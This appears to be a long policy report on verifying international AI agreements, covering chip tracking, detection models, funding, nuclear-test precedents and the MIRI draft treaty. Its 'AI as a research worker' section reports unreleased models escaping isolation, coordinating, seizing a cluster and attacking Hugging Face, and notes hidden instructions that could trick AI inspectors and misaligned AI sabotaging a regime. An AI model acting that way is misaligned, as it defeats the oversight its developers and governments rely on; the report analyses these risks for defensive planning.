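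In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because of distributed training. If developers can train a model across many small sites, inspectors can no longer concentrate on large buildings, whereas tracking chips covers sites of any size. Chips are also closer to the activity that the agreement regulates, and they come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors can monitor. Scher and Thiergart would locate each chip once, at the factory or through declarations and inspections, and then keep track of it with cameras or location checks. They would still monitor data centers, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

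Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports this approach. They divide the task into controlling new chips, monitoring known sites and finding hidden capacity, and conclude that finding hidden capacity would be the first to fail as thresholds fall. If states controlled all new chips, inspectors would only have to find chips already hidden when the agreement began. But tracking can't recover chips that disappeared before it started and, going by the smuggling estimates, hundreds of thousands already have.

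### How detection limits a violation

So far the example has assumed that the hidden cluster runs for exactly 180 days. In practice, a whistleblower, a satellite image or a customs record could expose it at any time. The simplest model assumes a constant detection rate *m* per month, which makes the chance of staying hidden fall exponentially:

chance of staying hidden for *t* months = e^(−*mt*)

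If inspectors stop the project as soon as they detect it, a project planned to last *T* months will run on average for

(1 − e^(−*mT*)) ÷ *m* months

The 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a month, which gives the following results for a six-month project.

| Detection rate per month | Average time to detection if the project never ended | Chance of completing six months | Expected compute |
|---|---|---|---|
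| 0 | Never detected | 100% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 0.1 | 10 months | 55% | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 0.25 | 4 months | 22% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 5% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

At the highest rate, one project in 20 reaches the end, but the expected compute falls by only two-thirds because projects use compute until inspectors catch them. The chance of completing the run is the better measure of risk if an unfinished model is harmless, but the expected compute matters more if a half-trained model is dangerous.

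Assuming a constant detection rate is probably too optimistic, since some projects are better hidden than others. Suppose half of all projects face a detection rate of 0.5 a month and the other half face 0.02. Then 47% of projects would last six months undetected, nearly all of them well hidden, compared with 21% if every project faced the average rate of 0.26. Two years without a detection would therefore be less reassuring than the formula implies.

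*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a constant detection rate to ask when two rival countries could sustain a pause. In the main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. A 32% chance of detection in that time is just enough to deter it, because getting caught would restart a race that both countries want to avoid. At that rate, the average time to detection is 31 months, and a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of catching up undetected.

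Reducing that chance to 10% would take a detection rate of about 0.19 a month, six times as high. In Gan's example, the countries would pay for at most about 0.056, which is enough for deterrence but gives only a 49% chance of detection within a year.

Deterrence also gets harder during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and double their compute every six months. After two years, a secret project would need only 5.7 months to catch up, and inspectors would have less than half as long to find it. Voluntary cooperation becomes unsustainable after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 32 months, while doubling it would make cooperation impossible from the start. These dates depend on invented values for winning, losing and avoiding catastrophe, so they illustrate how the factors interact and aren't forecasts.

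### Models of covert AI projects

The most detailed estimate of what a covert project could achieve comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its *Plan A* scenario, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to put nearly all their chips in data centers that both can audit. The two countries pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

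AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the US government also acts competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later.

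This is a lot of compute in absolute terms. At 40% utilization, 1.5 million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two days and 10²⁷ in less than three weeks, so they would quickly pass every threshold in the first table. The AI Futures Project is less worried because it compares the hidden project with the legal ones, which would have vastly more chips. It estimates that a project with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long (80% range 3.5 to 8) to get through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade.

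A rough calculation suggests that a covert project's speed would depend heavily on its share of the world's compute. Suppose a leading company has 10%, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and could get through the explosion in 18 months. A covert project with 1%, a tenth as much, would take nine years, or between five and 12 years across the 80% range. If each tenfold reduction has the same effect, a project with 0.1% would take 54 years, and one with 3% would take less than four.

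The 3% in that last case is roughly the share that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already taken to China by the end of 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centers, where inspectors could find them, and a government would have to gather them secretly before using them for one project. But *Plan A* assumes much tighter control of chips than the United States has managed so far.

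Its estimates also assume that the covert project can't steal a finished model from a legal one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members disagreed about covert projects and that their analysis remains very uncertain. New algorithms are another weak point, since ideas can spread to a secret project even when chips can't. *Plan A* therefore restricts algorithmic research while letting the legal stock of chips grow, which makes any fixed hidden stock a smaller share of the total. But if the agreement collapsed, governments and companies could quickly redirect the much larger legal stock to the restricted research.

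## Who pays for and owns verification research

IFP wrote in August 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, but it gave no breakdown. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop that May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that co-hosted it. Many of the attendees probably work mainly in neighboring fields such as cryptography, so both figures could be right. Both are well below the 287 contributors OpenAI credited for GPT-4.

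Nonprofits such as RAND and MIRI have produced many of the designs, and the small companies Amodo and Lucid Computing are building pilots. University groups work on components: Harvard researchers on making AI outputs repeatable, a University of Illinois group on cryptographic proofs, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute on detecting tampering. Nearly all the treaty-oriented work takes place outside China, and Cankaya described the community doing it in mainland China as "essentially nonexistent".

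Nobody appears to have published a total for the field's funding. If each of the 50 people costs $300,000 a year in salary, equipment and overhead, the total is about $15 million, but that is only a guess at the scale. The known sums are small:

- Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, open until June 2025, planned to award between $2 million and $10 million for tools built into or around AI chips.
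- Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, gave Epoch AI $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public data center tracker, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. It added $22.7 million in October, but as general support for all of Epoch AI's research.

Philanthropists could afford to fund much more verification research. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, and that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion. Coefficient Giving is looking for people to take on "secure compute verification", which suggests it lacks people to fund. The OpenAI Foundation has other priorities, and its $130 million AI resilience program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, safer models and young people, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The Next Web also warns that such funding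 tends to shrink when AI shares fall.

Governments, too, have mostly funded other work. In *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the US standards agency NIST proposes raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. The plans mention testing commercial AI systems, studying cyber and biological threats and analyzing Chinese models, but not checking what data centers compute.

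Two announcements since August show that companies will contribute to public projects. In October, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged a total of $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a federal science consortium, according to Wilkinson (2026), *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. In December, leading US companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Neither program is designed to help states check on each other.

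### What the United States spent on detecting nuclear tests

The US government paid for nuclear test monitoring on a far larger scale. The Department of Defense started Project Vela on September 2, 1959, and put its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in charge. American policy was to join a test ban only if an effective control system policed it, according to *Vela Uniform, the Nation’s Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from the period. Vela was therefore partly an attempt to meet that condition.

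The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, not counting satellites. US consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since the mid-1960s, so that is about $2 billion in today's money, or $200 million a year. By 1997, after prices had risen fivefold, test-ban monitoring research still received a similar amount.

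| Spending | Amount at the time | Rough yearly amount in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Vela seismology, 1959–69 | $202 million in total | $200 million |
| US test-ban monitoring research, fiscal year 1997 | $99 million | $200 million |
| CAISI, all activities, before the proposed increase | $11 million | $11 million |
| AI verification worldwide (illustrative) | 50 people at $300,000 each | $15 million |

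The United States still spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nuclear nonproliferation research, much of it at its national laboratories. The IAEA spends well over €100 million a year on safeguards and employs hundreds of people to carry them out, though most of the money pays for inspections rather than research.

The comparison exaggerates the cost of treaty verification, because Vela also served defense and intelligence. Its official purpose was to detect foreign nuclear explosions and determine their characteristics, which the Pentagon would have wanted to do even without a treaty. Much of the money went to building and running networks of seismometers, while AI verification consists mostly of designs and small experiments. Fifty people couldn't usefully spend $200 million a year. The figures show how much a government spent once it treated monitoring as a matter of national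 security, and they shouldn't be read as an estimate of what AI verification needs.

The Vela satellites were a separate expense. The first pair was launched on October 16, 1963, six days after the Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). These satellites monitored space for explosions. Only the fourth pair, launched in April 1967, also monitored Earth and could detect explosions deep in the atmosphere. The United States therefore accepted limits before its best monitoring equipment was in place and relied on other methods in the meantime.

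Later funding was less steady. ARPA's seismic research budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, not adjusted for inflation. In the 1990s, a university program had budget trouble every year, and the National Research Council reports that many leading seismologists chose not to take part. AI verification has to recruit engineers from far better-paid jobs, and it could lose people the same way if it depends on one-year grants.

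### What the owner decides

Whoever pays for the research largely decides which problems it solves. Longview Philanthropy favored mechanisms that would work with existing chips and could be in use within one to five years. It did not prioritize direct work on detecting back doors in hardware, although it would consider paying for surveys of the problem. Those priorities were reasonable for enforcing American export controls quickly, but back doors would be among a Chinese inspector's first worries about an American chip.

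Customers and auditors want proof that a company is running the model it says it is, and according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that provides it. There is no comparable market for proof that a data center isn't training a forbidden model. IFP considers most verification tools too far from commercial use for industry to develop on its own. Amodo has said it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims they most want to verify.

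Ownership also determines who gets to test tools on frontier hardware. A rack of the latest chips can cost over $3 million, so even the largest sum Longview planned to award would have bought only about three, with little left for engineers. Independent researchers therefore depend on chipmakers and AI companies for access. Safety investigators can depend on AI companies too. When the evaluator METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI tokens METR used, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. This would give a rival government an easy reason to dismiss METR's findings, even if they were unbiased. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would weaken this objection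 for domestic audits.

Vela is a poor guide to whether a rival would accept a verification tool, because the United States built and launched the satellites and read the data itself. Moscow didn't have to trust them, since the data only had to convince American leaders. The closest equivalent for AI is IFP's proposal that intelligence agencies track foreign computing power on their own. A network tap in a Chinese data center, by contrast, would need China's permission, and China would have to believe that the tap did only what its designers claimed. An American agency could be the sole owner of a tool like Vela, but sole American ownership could make a tap useless because China might not trust it.

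Vela is a better guide to getting a prototype into use. Los Alamos designed the radiation sensors, Sandia designed the onboard logic, and the company TRW built the satellites for the Air Force, which launched them. In March 1971 ARPA declared that the program had met its technical objectives and handed it to the Air Force. The satellites kept working until 1984. AI verification has researchers designing tools, as Los Alamos did, but no equivalent of the Air Force. According to IFP, no organization has a mandate to make sure the tools could be deployed if governments needed them soon.

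### A consortium of government and industry

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which CAISI and industry would lead together. It would set goals and deadlines, award grants, arrange access to hardware, and coordinate the construction of a pilot data center whose workloads outsiders could verify. It would also advise American diplomats on which agreements verification tools could support.

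Philanthropists could set up AIVEC alone, but IFP thinks government involvement will probably be crucial, because leading AI companies may not collaborate closely unless the government brings them together, and officials know best what a future agreement would need to verify. By early December 2026, four months after the proposal, nobody appeared to have announced such a consortium. NIST's AI Consortium, which it recently reorganized into six task groups, is an existing model for working with companies, but its work is on measuring and testing AI systems.

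CAISI would need to grow to take on this role. IFP proposes a minimum of 184 staff and $84 million a year, three times the funding the administration requested for 2027. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has recommended $50 million to $100 million. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million a year, according to Transformer. In June, Transformer doubted that the bill would pass, because House Democrats were likely to oppose it and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical. If CAISI spent a quarter of an $84 million budget on verification, that $21 million would exceed the illustrative figure for the whole field today.

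One objection to AIVEC is that the companies subject to future limits would help decide which limits inspectors can check. A company that feared a cap on experiments might push for research into monitoring chatbots instead. Excluding the companies would be worse, since they have the hardware and many of the experts. But funders could reserve some grants for work that AIVEC's industry members don't choose.

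CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, apparently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Access to the White House could help the center get decisions made, and IFP wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official. But closer ties to the president's staff will make it harder for the center to present its tools as neutral.

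IFP concedes that US government involvement might reduce foreign confidence in the technology. It would prefer that other governments take part in the research or at least be able to observe it, but it considers speed more important. Putting speed first is reasonable for tools that the US government would use by itself or at home, but riskier for devices that China would have to install, because negotiations could then take longer and cancel out the time saved on research.

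Congress or the administration could also put the research under other agencies. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposed a broader consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Companies would contribute computing credits and model access and keep full commercial rights to the results, which the government could use for any public purpose. These terms might attract companies, but a treaty would also require letting foreign inspectors study the designs. IFP wants DARPA and NSF to run their own programs alongside AIVEC. NSF has already allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to a suitable scheme for independent research organizations, so Congress wouldn't need to approve new money.

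### Research shared between rivals

The best precedent for shared work is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size. In the experiment, each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site and let the other's scientists measure it with their own instruments. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with a new verification protocol. The experiment helped bring this about, as did rapidly improving relations between the two countries.

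An AI version might begin with the jointly verified data center that Harack and colleagues proposed. American and Chinese engineers could try to smuggle data out of it and compare results before either government relied on it. IFP suggested using a US–China dialogue planned for September 2026 to begin discussing which tools each side would accept. It also wants the ten members of an international network of AI institutes to work with countries outside the network, including China. Some of the necessary contacts exist. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from a May meeting on AI safety, lists participants from Huawei, two Chinese universities and Japan's AI Safety Institute.

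Joint research by the United States and China would probably take longer to start, and either government could halt it during an unrelated dispute. It could also teach each side how to attack the other's equipment. American export controls would make it hard to send the newest chips to a laboratory in China, and China has few specialists to contribute. But joint research could produce a device that both sides accept sooner than separate work would. Suppose American engineers could build a device alone in three years, and Chinese experts then needed two more to examine it. A joint project that took four years and ended with both sides accepting the device would save a year. If relations collapsed after two years, though, the project might produce nothing.

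The rivals could reduce that risk by each building their own tools, much as each used their own instruments in 1988, and inviting the other to attack them. Participants at the AViD workshop discussed open-source sensor designs, which a rival could inspect or build for itself. Lucid Computing has similarly agreed to publish its test results, including failures. If cooperation ended, each side would still have its own equipment and a record of how the other had tried to break it.

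## What could speed the research up

More money and people can shorten some of the work between a paper design and a working verification regime. Hiring more engineers can produce software and prototypes sooner, and paying several groups of attackers to work at once can speed up hostile testing. Money does much less to speed up chip design and manufacture, because even a finished design spends months in the factory. Extra technicians help with installation, but they still need access to hundreds of working data centers. The pace of negotiations depends on the governments involved.

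It is especially hard for one country to speed up a rival's vetting. Cankaya assumes that each side will distrust any chip it didn't make itself, even after inspecting it, so American spending on security tests would do little to reassure China. Cankaya would avoid much of this vetting by having each side rely only on its own chips, so that both would have to trust only simple analog parts that they can inspect. China would then have to build its own share of the equipment, but it could do so at the same time as the United States.

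The table covers the same hypothetical monitoring device, which takes four and a half years to get ready. All the figures are illustrative, and the last column shows only the months each step adds to the schedule.

| Step | Original schedule | Research time halved | Later steps also started early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype and software | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Hostile testing and repairs | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
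| Manufacture | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Installation | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Negotiation and the rival's vetting | 6 months | 6 months | 0 months |
| Total | 54 months | 42 months | 30 months |

Research takes only 24 of the 54 months, so halving it saves 12 months, or 22% of the total. Letting the factory prepare and the rival examine the device while the hostile tests are still running saves another 12 months. This is risky because a flaw that forced a redesign would waste much of the early work.

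Funding several designs at once reduces the chance that one failed test will send the whole effort back to the start, though it doesn't speed up work on any single design. If each design has a 40% chance of passing its tests, the chance that at least one of three independent designs will pass is 78% (1 − 0.6³). The chance is lower if all three share a weakness, such as dependence on one chipmaker's signing keys. Amodo wants many more teams to build their own designs so that governments have more than one plan to choose from.

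In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year program costing about $30 million to develop a guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, as in the FlexHEG design. They expect it to produce a prototype that works in a realistic environment, which chipmakers would then have to turn into a product. The program could fund competing teams, as DARPA does, or a single nonprofit team, which might move faster. Ammann and Dalrymple think either would be better than unconnected academic grants, which they expect to produce slow and scattered work.

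Choosing simpler tools can save more time than rushing complicated ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates methods by whether engineers could implement them securely with one year of lead time. It rates limiting the bandwidth between chips as "yes" and re-running samples of a model's output as "probably". Memory wipes may be impractical because inspectors would have to erase more than 99.99% of a server rack's memory.

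Bandwidth limits work because training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. A full set of updates to a 100-billion-parameter model takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a 1,000-word answer takes up a few kilobytes. Better compression would narrow that gap, so the limits would need regular review.

### Testbeds, prizes and mock agreements

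Verification researchers are short of hardware they are allowed to break. IFP says one state-of-the-art AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. Its proposed consortium, AIVEC, would gather machines from AI companies and cloud providers into shared testbeds that researchers could tamper with freely. This would shorten each round of building, attacking and repairing. If a device needs three rounds, cutting each from four months to two would save six months.

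A much smaller facility already exists. In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid Computing offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results. They can practice installing power and network monitors there, but Lucid doesn't guarantee access to AI chips.

The field is also short of people. Small prizes could draw in specialists funders have never heard of, because a funder only has to state a problem and pay whoever solves it. IFP suggests a prize for using power and temperature readings to identify what kind of work a data center did, even when the operator tries to disguise it.

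Another prize would reward faster zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computer performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. These proofs are far too slow for frontier AI today. IFP points to the ZPrize competitions, which paid out more than $4 million for speeding up this kind of cryptography. Average gains ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, and reached 150-fold in one category. If the proofs became fast enough, Cankaya would use them in place of the secure cluster that re-runs samples, which is one of the hardest things for rivals to build together.

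IFP's more ambitious contest is meant to ease the shortage of attackers. National AI institutes, companies and other teams would submit verification systems, and judges would choose the best. Each winning team would receive a research budget and full access to a cluster of less than one megawatt, or up to about 1,000 H100s, for running real AI work. The teams would make mock agreements with one another, such as one that allows running finished models but not pretraining new ones. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one.

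The contest could also show diplomats which rules to avoid. One rule IFP suggests trying would allow reinforcement learning only if its purpose is to make a model better aligned with human intentions. IFP thinks that rule may be impossible to verify even in principle.

Surviving the contest would still be weak evidence that a tool could withstand a hostile state. IFP says it is virtually impossible for a mock competition to match what the best national intelligence services could do. Contestants are unlikely to blackmail an employee or plant a back door in a chip, so judges would have to assess such attacks on paper. Cankaya adds that a state could rehearse in secret on a replica of the equipment and use only the attacks that worked reliably.

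Tools that each pass their tests may still fail to work together. IFP's pilot data center is meant to show that a complete system can handle frontier AI work at an acceptable cost. IFP expects to need a series of pilots, with US intelligence agencies trying to evade the checks. Pilots could also show how long technicians take to install and inspect each device, which would make estimates for larger sites much less speculative.

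IFP wants DARPA and the NSF to fill the gaps that industry leaves. DARPA would pay for complete prototypes, and the NSF would fund the underlying science and equipment too expensive for a single university laboratory. The two agencies already work with CAISI on a related program, AI Forge. DARPA (2026) says the program will give university researchers access to frontier-scale computing and models. Its three research areas are interpretability (how models work internally), AI control and resistance to attack, so compute verification would have to be added as a fourth. Verification researchers would also need hardware they can physically open, which remote access doesn't provide.

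### Mechanisms that need an early start

Some mechanisms take years to develop even with generous funding, so the work has to begin before governments know whether they will need them. Scher and Thiergart list six in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their estimates date from November 2024.

| Mechanism | Lead time | Why late money is a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
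| FlexHEG | 1–3 years as an addition to existing chips; 2–5 years in new chips, including time to replace old ones | Design, testing and production have to follow one another |
| Data center that both sides trust | Possibly years of collaboration | Each side must satisfy itself that no supplier has planted a back door |
| Inference-only chips | At least 2 years, plus mass production | The chips must be useless for training even as training methods improve |
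| Strong security for model weights | Possibly many years | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Tracking of existing chips | No estimate | Resold chips become harder to trace |
| Tracking of the chip supply chain | No estimate | Inspectors may never find chips that left the factory unrecorded |

Weight security is on the list because inspectors can monitor a model's use only if they know where all the copies are. They can watch the sites if the weights stay in a few data centers, but if someone steals the weights, the model could be running anywhere with enough chips.

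Tracking needs little new technology, so governments could start immediately. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or infrastructure support for universities and startups that move their chips into large data centers, which would leave fewer sites to inspect. The case for inference-only chips is weaker because a skilled state could probably approximate the training operations that some current chips lack, or perform them on other chips.

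Some early spending may prove unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that several layers of ordinary security might make a shared data center safe enough even with insecure chips. Specialist companies may also have a head start on tamper-proof enclosures. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* includes a guess that one published timeline for chip mechanisms could be shortened by about a year, but describes that figure as quite uncertain.

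### AI as a research worker

AI could do much of the work that the field's few specialists don't have time for. IFP reports that Anthropic's models outperformed two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the humans, in a similar period of five to seven days. Verification research includes many comparable tasks. Models can write the software that compares a re-run with the original records, devise ways to disguise a training run, and search a protocol for any sequence of steps that would let cheating go undetected.

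They are also good at finding ways to attack computer systems. In July 2026, copies of unreleased OpenAI models found ways to communicate despite the company's attempts to isolate them. According to IFP, they told one another about software flaws, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside organizations, including Hugging Face. Models with those skills could expose weaknesses in verification equipment before a treaty depended on it. IFP notes that early access to new models has let defenders find and patch some software flaws before attackers could exploit them.

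The same incident is a good reason not to let AI systems build or run the equipment unsupervised. Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might sabotage the regime it was supposed to protect. A rival would also worry that the AI's developers had told it to leave a back door.

Formal verification could reduce this problem for software. An AI could write a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Each government could check the proof with its own tools, so neither would have to trust the AI. But the proof wouldn't show that the specification was right, or that the chip running the program was sound.

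IFP also describes "AI inspectors", trusted AI systems that would read a company's confidential records, report only whether they had found a violation, and then wipe their memory. They could replace some specialized hardware, but a company might hide instructions in its records that trick an inspector into reporting no violation. IFP expects a continuing contest between such tricks and the defenses against them, and would check the inspectors' findings against those of other methods. The two governments would also have to agree on which AI to trust.

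Even excellent AI researchers couldn't shorten the slowest steps much. If AI cut prototyping and hostile testing in the illustrative schedule from 24 months to four, and nothing else changed, the total would fall from 54 months to 34. Manufacture, installation, negotiation and vetting would take 30 of those months.

The computation needed to train a given model would keep falling during those 30 months, perhaps much faster than in the earlier illustrations. IFP says training efficiency may be growing at least tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the end of the research would take only about 3 × 10²³ by the time the devices were in place.

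Attackers would improve as well. Scher and Thiergart cite a security study in which the most capable state operations resemble 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They suggest that with human-expert-level AI, such an operation might look more like 100,000 AIs. Defenders could use AI to improve their software at a similar pace, but they couldn't quickly replace millions of installed devices. Engineers could do as much as possible in updatable software, but each update would give an attacker another opening and the rival something new to vet.

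## Starting limits with cruder verification

Governments that don't want to wait for better devices can choose limits they can already verify. As IFP warned, those limits will be blunter, and the less inspectors can find out, the more useful work a limit will stop.

| Limit | How inspectors would check it | Could it start now? | Useful work it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips switched off | Power meters, seals, satellite images | Yes | Everything those chips did |
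| Cap the number of chips per site | Counting chips and tracing cables | Yes | Anything that needs a larger cluster |
| Ban all large training runs | Telling training apart from inference | Only with inspectors on site | Large scientific and medical models, unless exempt |
| Restrict what models learn | Examining the training data and code | Only with deep access to company secrets | Little, if negotiators draw the rule well |

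A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts, and satellites could detect when its cooling equipment stops. A meter with a 1% error could still miss 1,000 running chips, so inspectors would do better to disconnect the supply and seal the switch. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, which makes complete shutdown a reliable last resort at any known site. States could likewise halt production of new chips if they couldn't track it, since only a handful of factories make the essential parts.

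Counting chips can support a milder limit. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit computing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, as well as training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilization, a cluster at the speed cap would take about eight years to reach the training limit, so counting chips would almost be enough to enforce that limit. *Keep the Future Human* sets a speed cap ten times higher, and a cluster at that cap could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 289 days. Operators might evade either cap by linking several sites, so inspectors would have to check the connections too.

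Rules about content need the most precise verification tools. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives an example. To keep models from becoming good at AI research, an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of their training data and require them to score below a set level on tests of research skill. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer trained on the declared data, and methods for doing so aren't ready. They would also have to rule out hidden abilities, which no test can currently do.

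A limit on AI development can also shut down other uses of AI chips if inspectors can't tell the uses apart. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, with 600,000 serving customers and scientists and 400,000 developing new models, and it agrees to use no more than 100,000 for development. If inspectors can distinguish the two uses, the country switches off 300,000 development chips, and customers and scientists lose none. If they can't, they have to assume that any running chip might be developing a model, so only 100,000 can stay on. Customers and scientists then lose at least 500,000 of their 600,000 chips.

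US export controls already work somewhat like this. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to over a dozen countries, which affects harmless uses along with the military ones it wants to prevent. They think better ways to verify how buyers use the chips could replace some of these restrictions.

### Access in place of technology

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Chips that securely report their own location would be convenient, but inspectors can instead count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure no one removes any.

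Access to data centers could also help inspectors enforce a ban on large training runs by letting them check that the bandwidth between chips is limited. An operator could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and links between groups that are too slow for large-scale training but fast enough for a chatbot's answers. Inspectors would need to enter the building and monitor the cables, but they wouldn't need to see any code. If the operator did show them its code for a while, the inspectors could learn to recognize each kind of work from its power readings.

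This substitution doesn't work everywhere. Inspectors can enter only the sites they know about, and a government that fears spying may refuse the visits, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. Some checks also need equipment, no matter how many inspectors are present. For example, to re-run a rival's confidential work, inspectors need a computer that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they review to need years of research, even though they assume governments are strongly committed to cooperating.

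### The MIRI draft agreement

The most developed design that doesn't wait for new tools is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 and later revised. It would stop countries from building superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would collect declarations, coordinate inspections and propose updates to the rules. The agreement relies more on the two countries' own intelligence services for verification than an earlier draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, which relied on a central international agency.

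The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports the code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

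To enforce these limits, the draft would require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to locate, list and consolidate all these clusters, and would then update the list at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and treat a broken chip as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Chip factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

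Inspectors could use cameras, power readings, network measurements and re-runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. If these methods couldn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. The MIRI draft would therefore apply the limit even while verification tools were missing, rather than delay it until they were ready. Chip owners would lose the use of any chips that inspectors couldn't adequately check, so they would have a reason to help develop better tools.

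The deadlines are less consistent than the rules. The main text allows 120 days for registering every cluster above 16 H100s, but an appendix expects the smallest to take up to two years. The table compares the appendix's timetable with the time a cluster would need to break the 10²⁴ FLOP ban. (Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, so these times are shorter than those given earlier for the same number of chips.)

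| Cluster size in H100s | Registered by | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Less than 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 1.2 to 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 117 days to 2 years |

The timetable is just fast enough for the smallest clusters in each row, but a cluster of 9,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in less than two days, more than a week before its registration deadline. The first-day target also assumes that governments have already found the large sites, trained staff and prepared buildings for relocated chips. The timetable is therefore a plan for carrying out an agreement quickly after long preparation, much like the INF Treaty inspections.

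If one country suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. Each country would accept at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council would need consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence.

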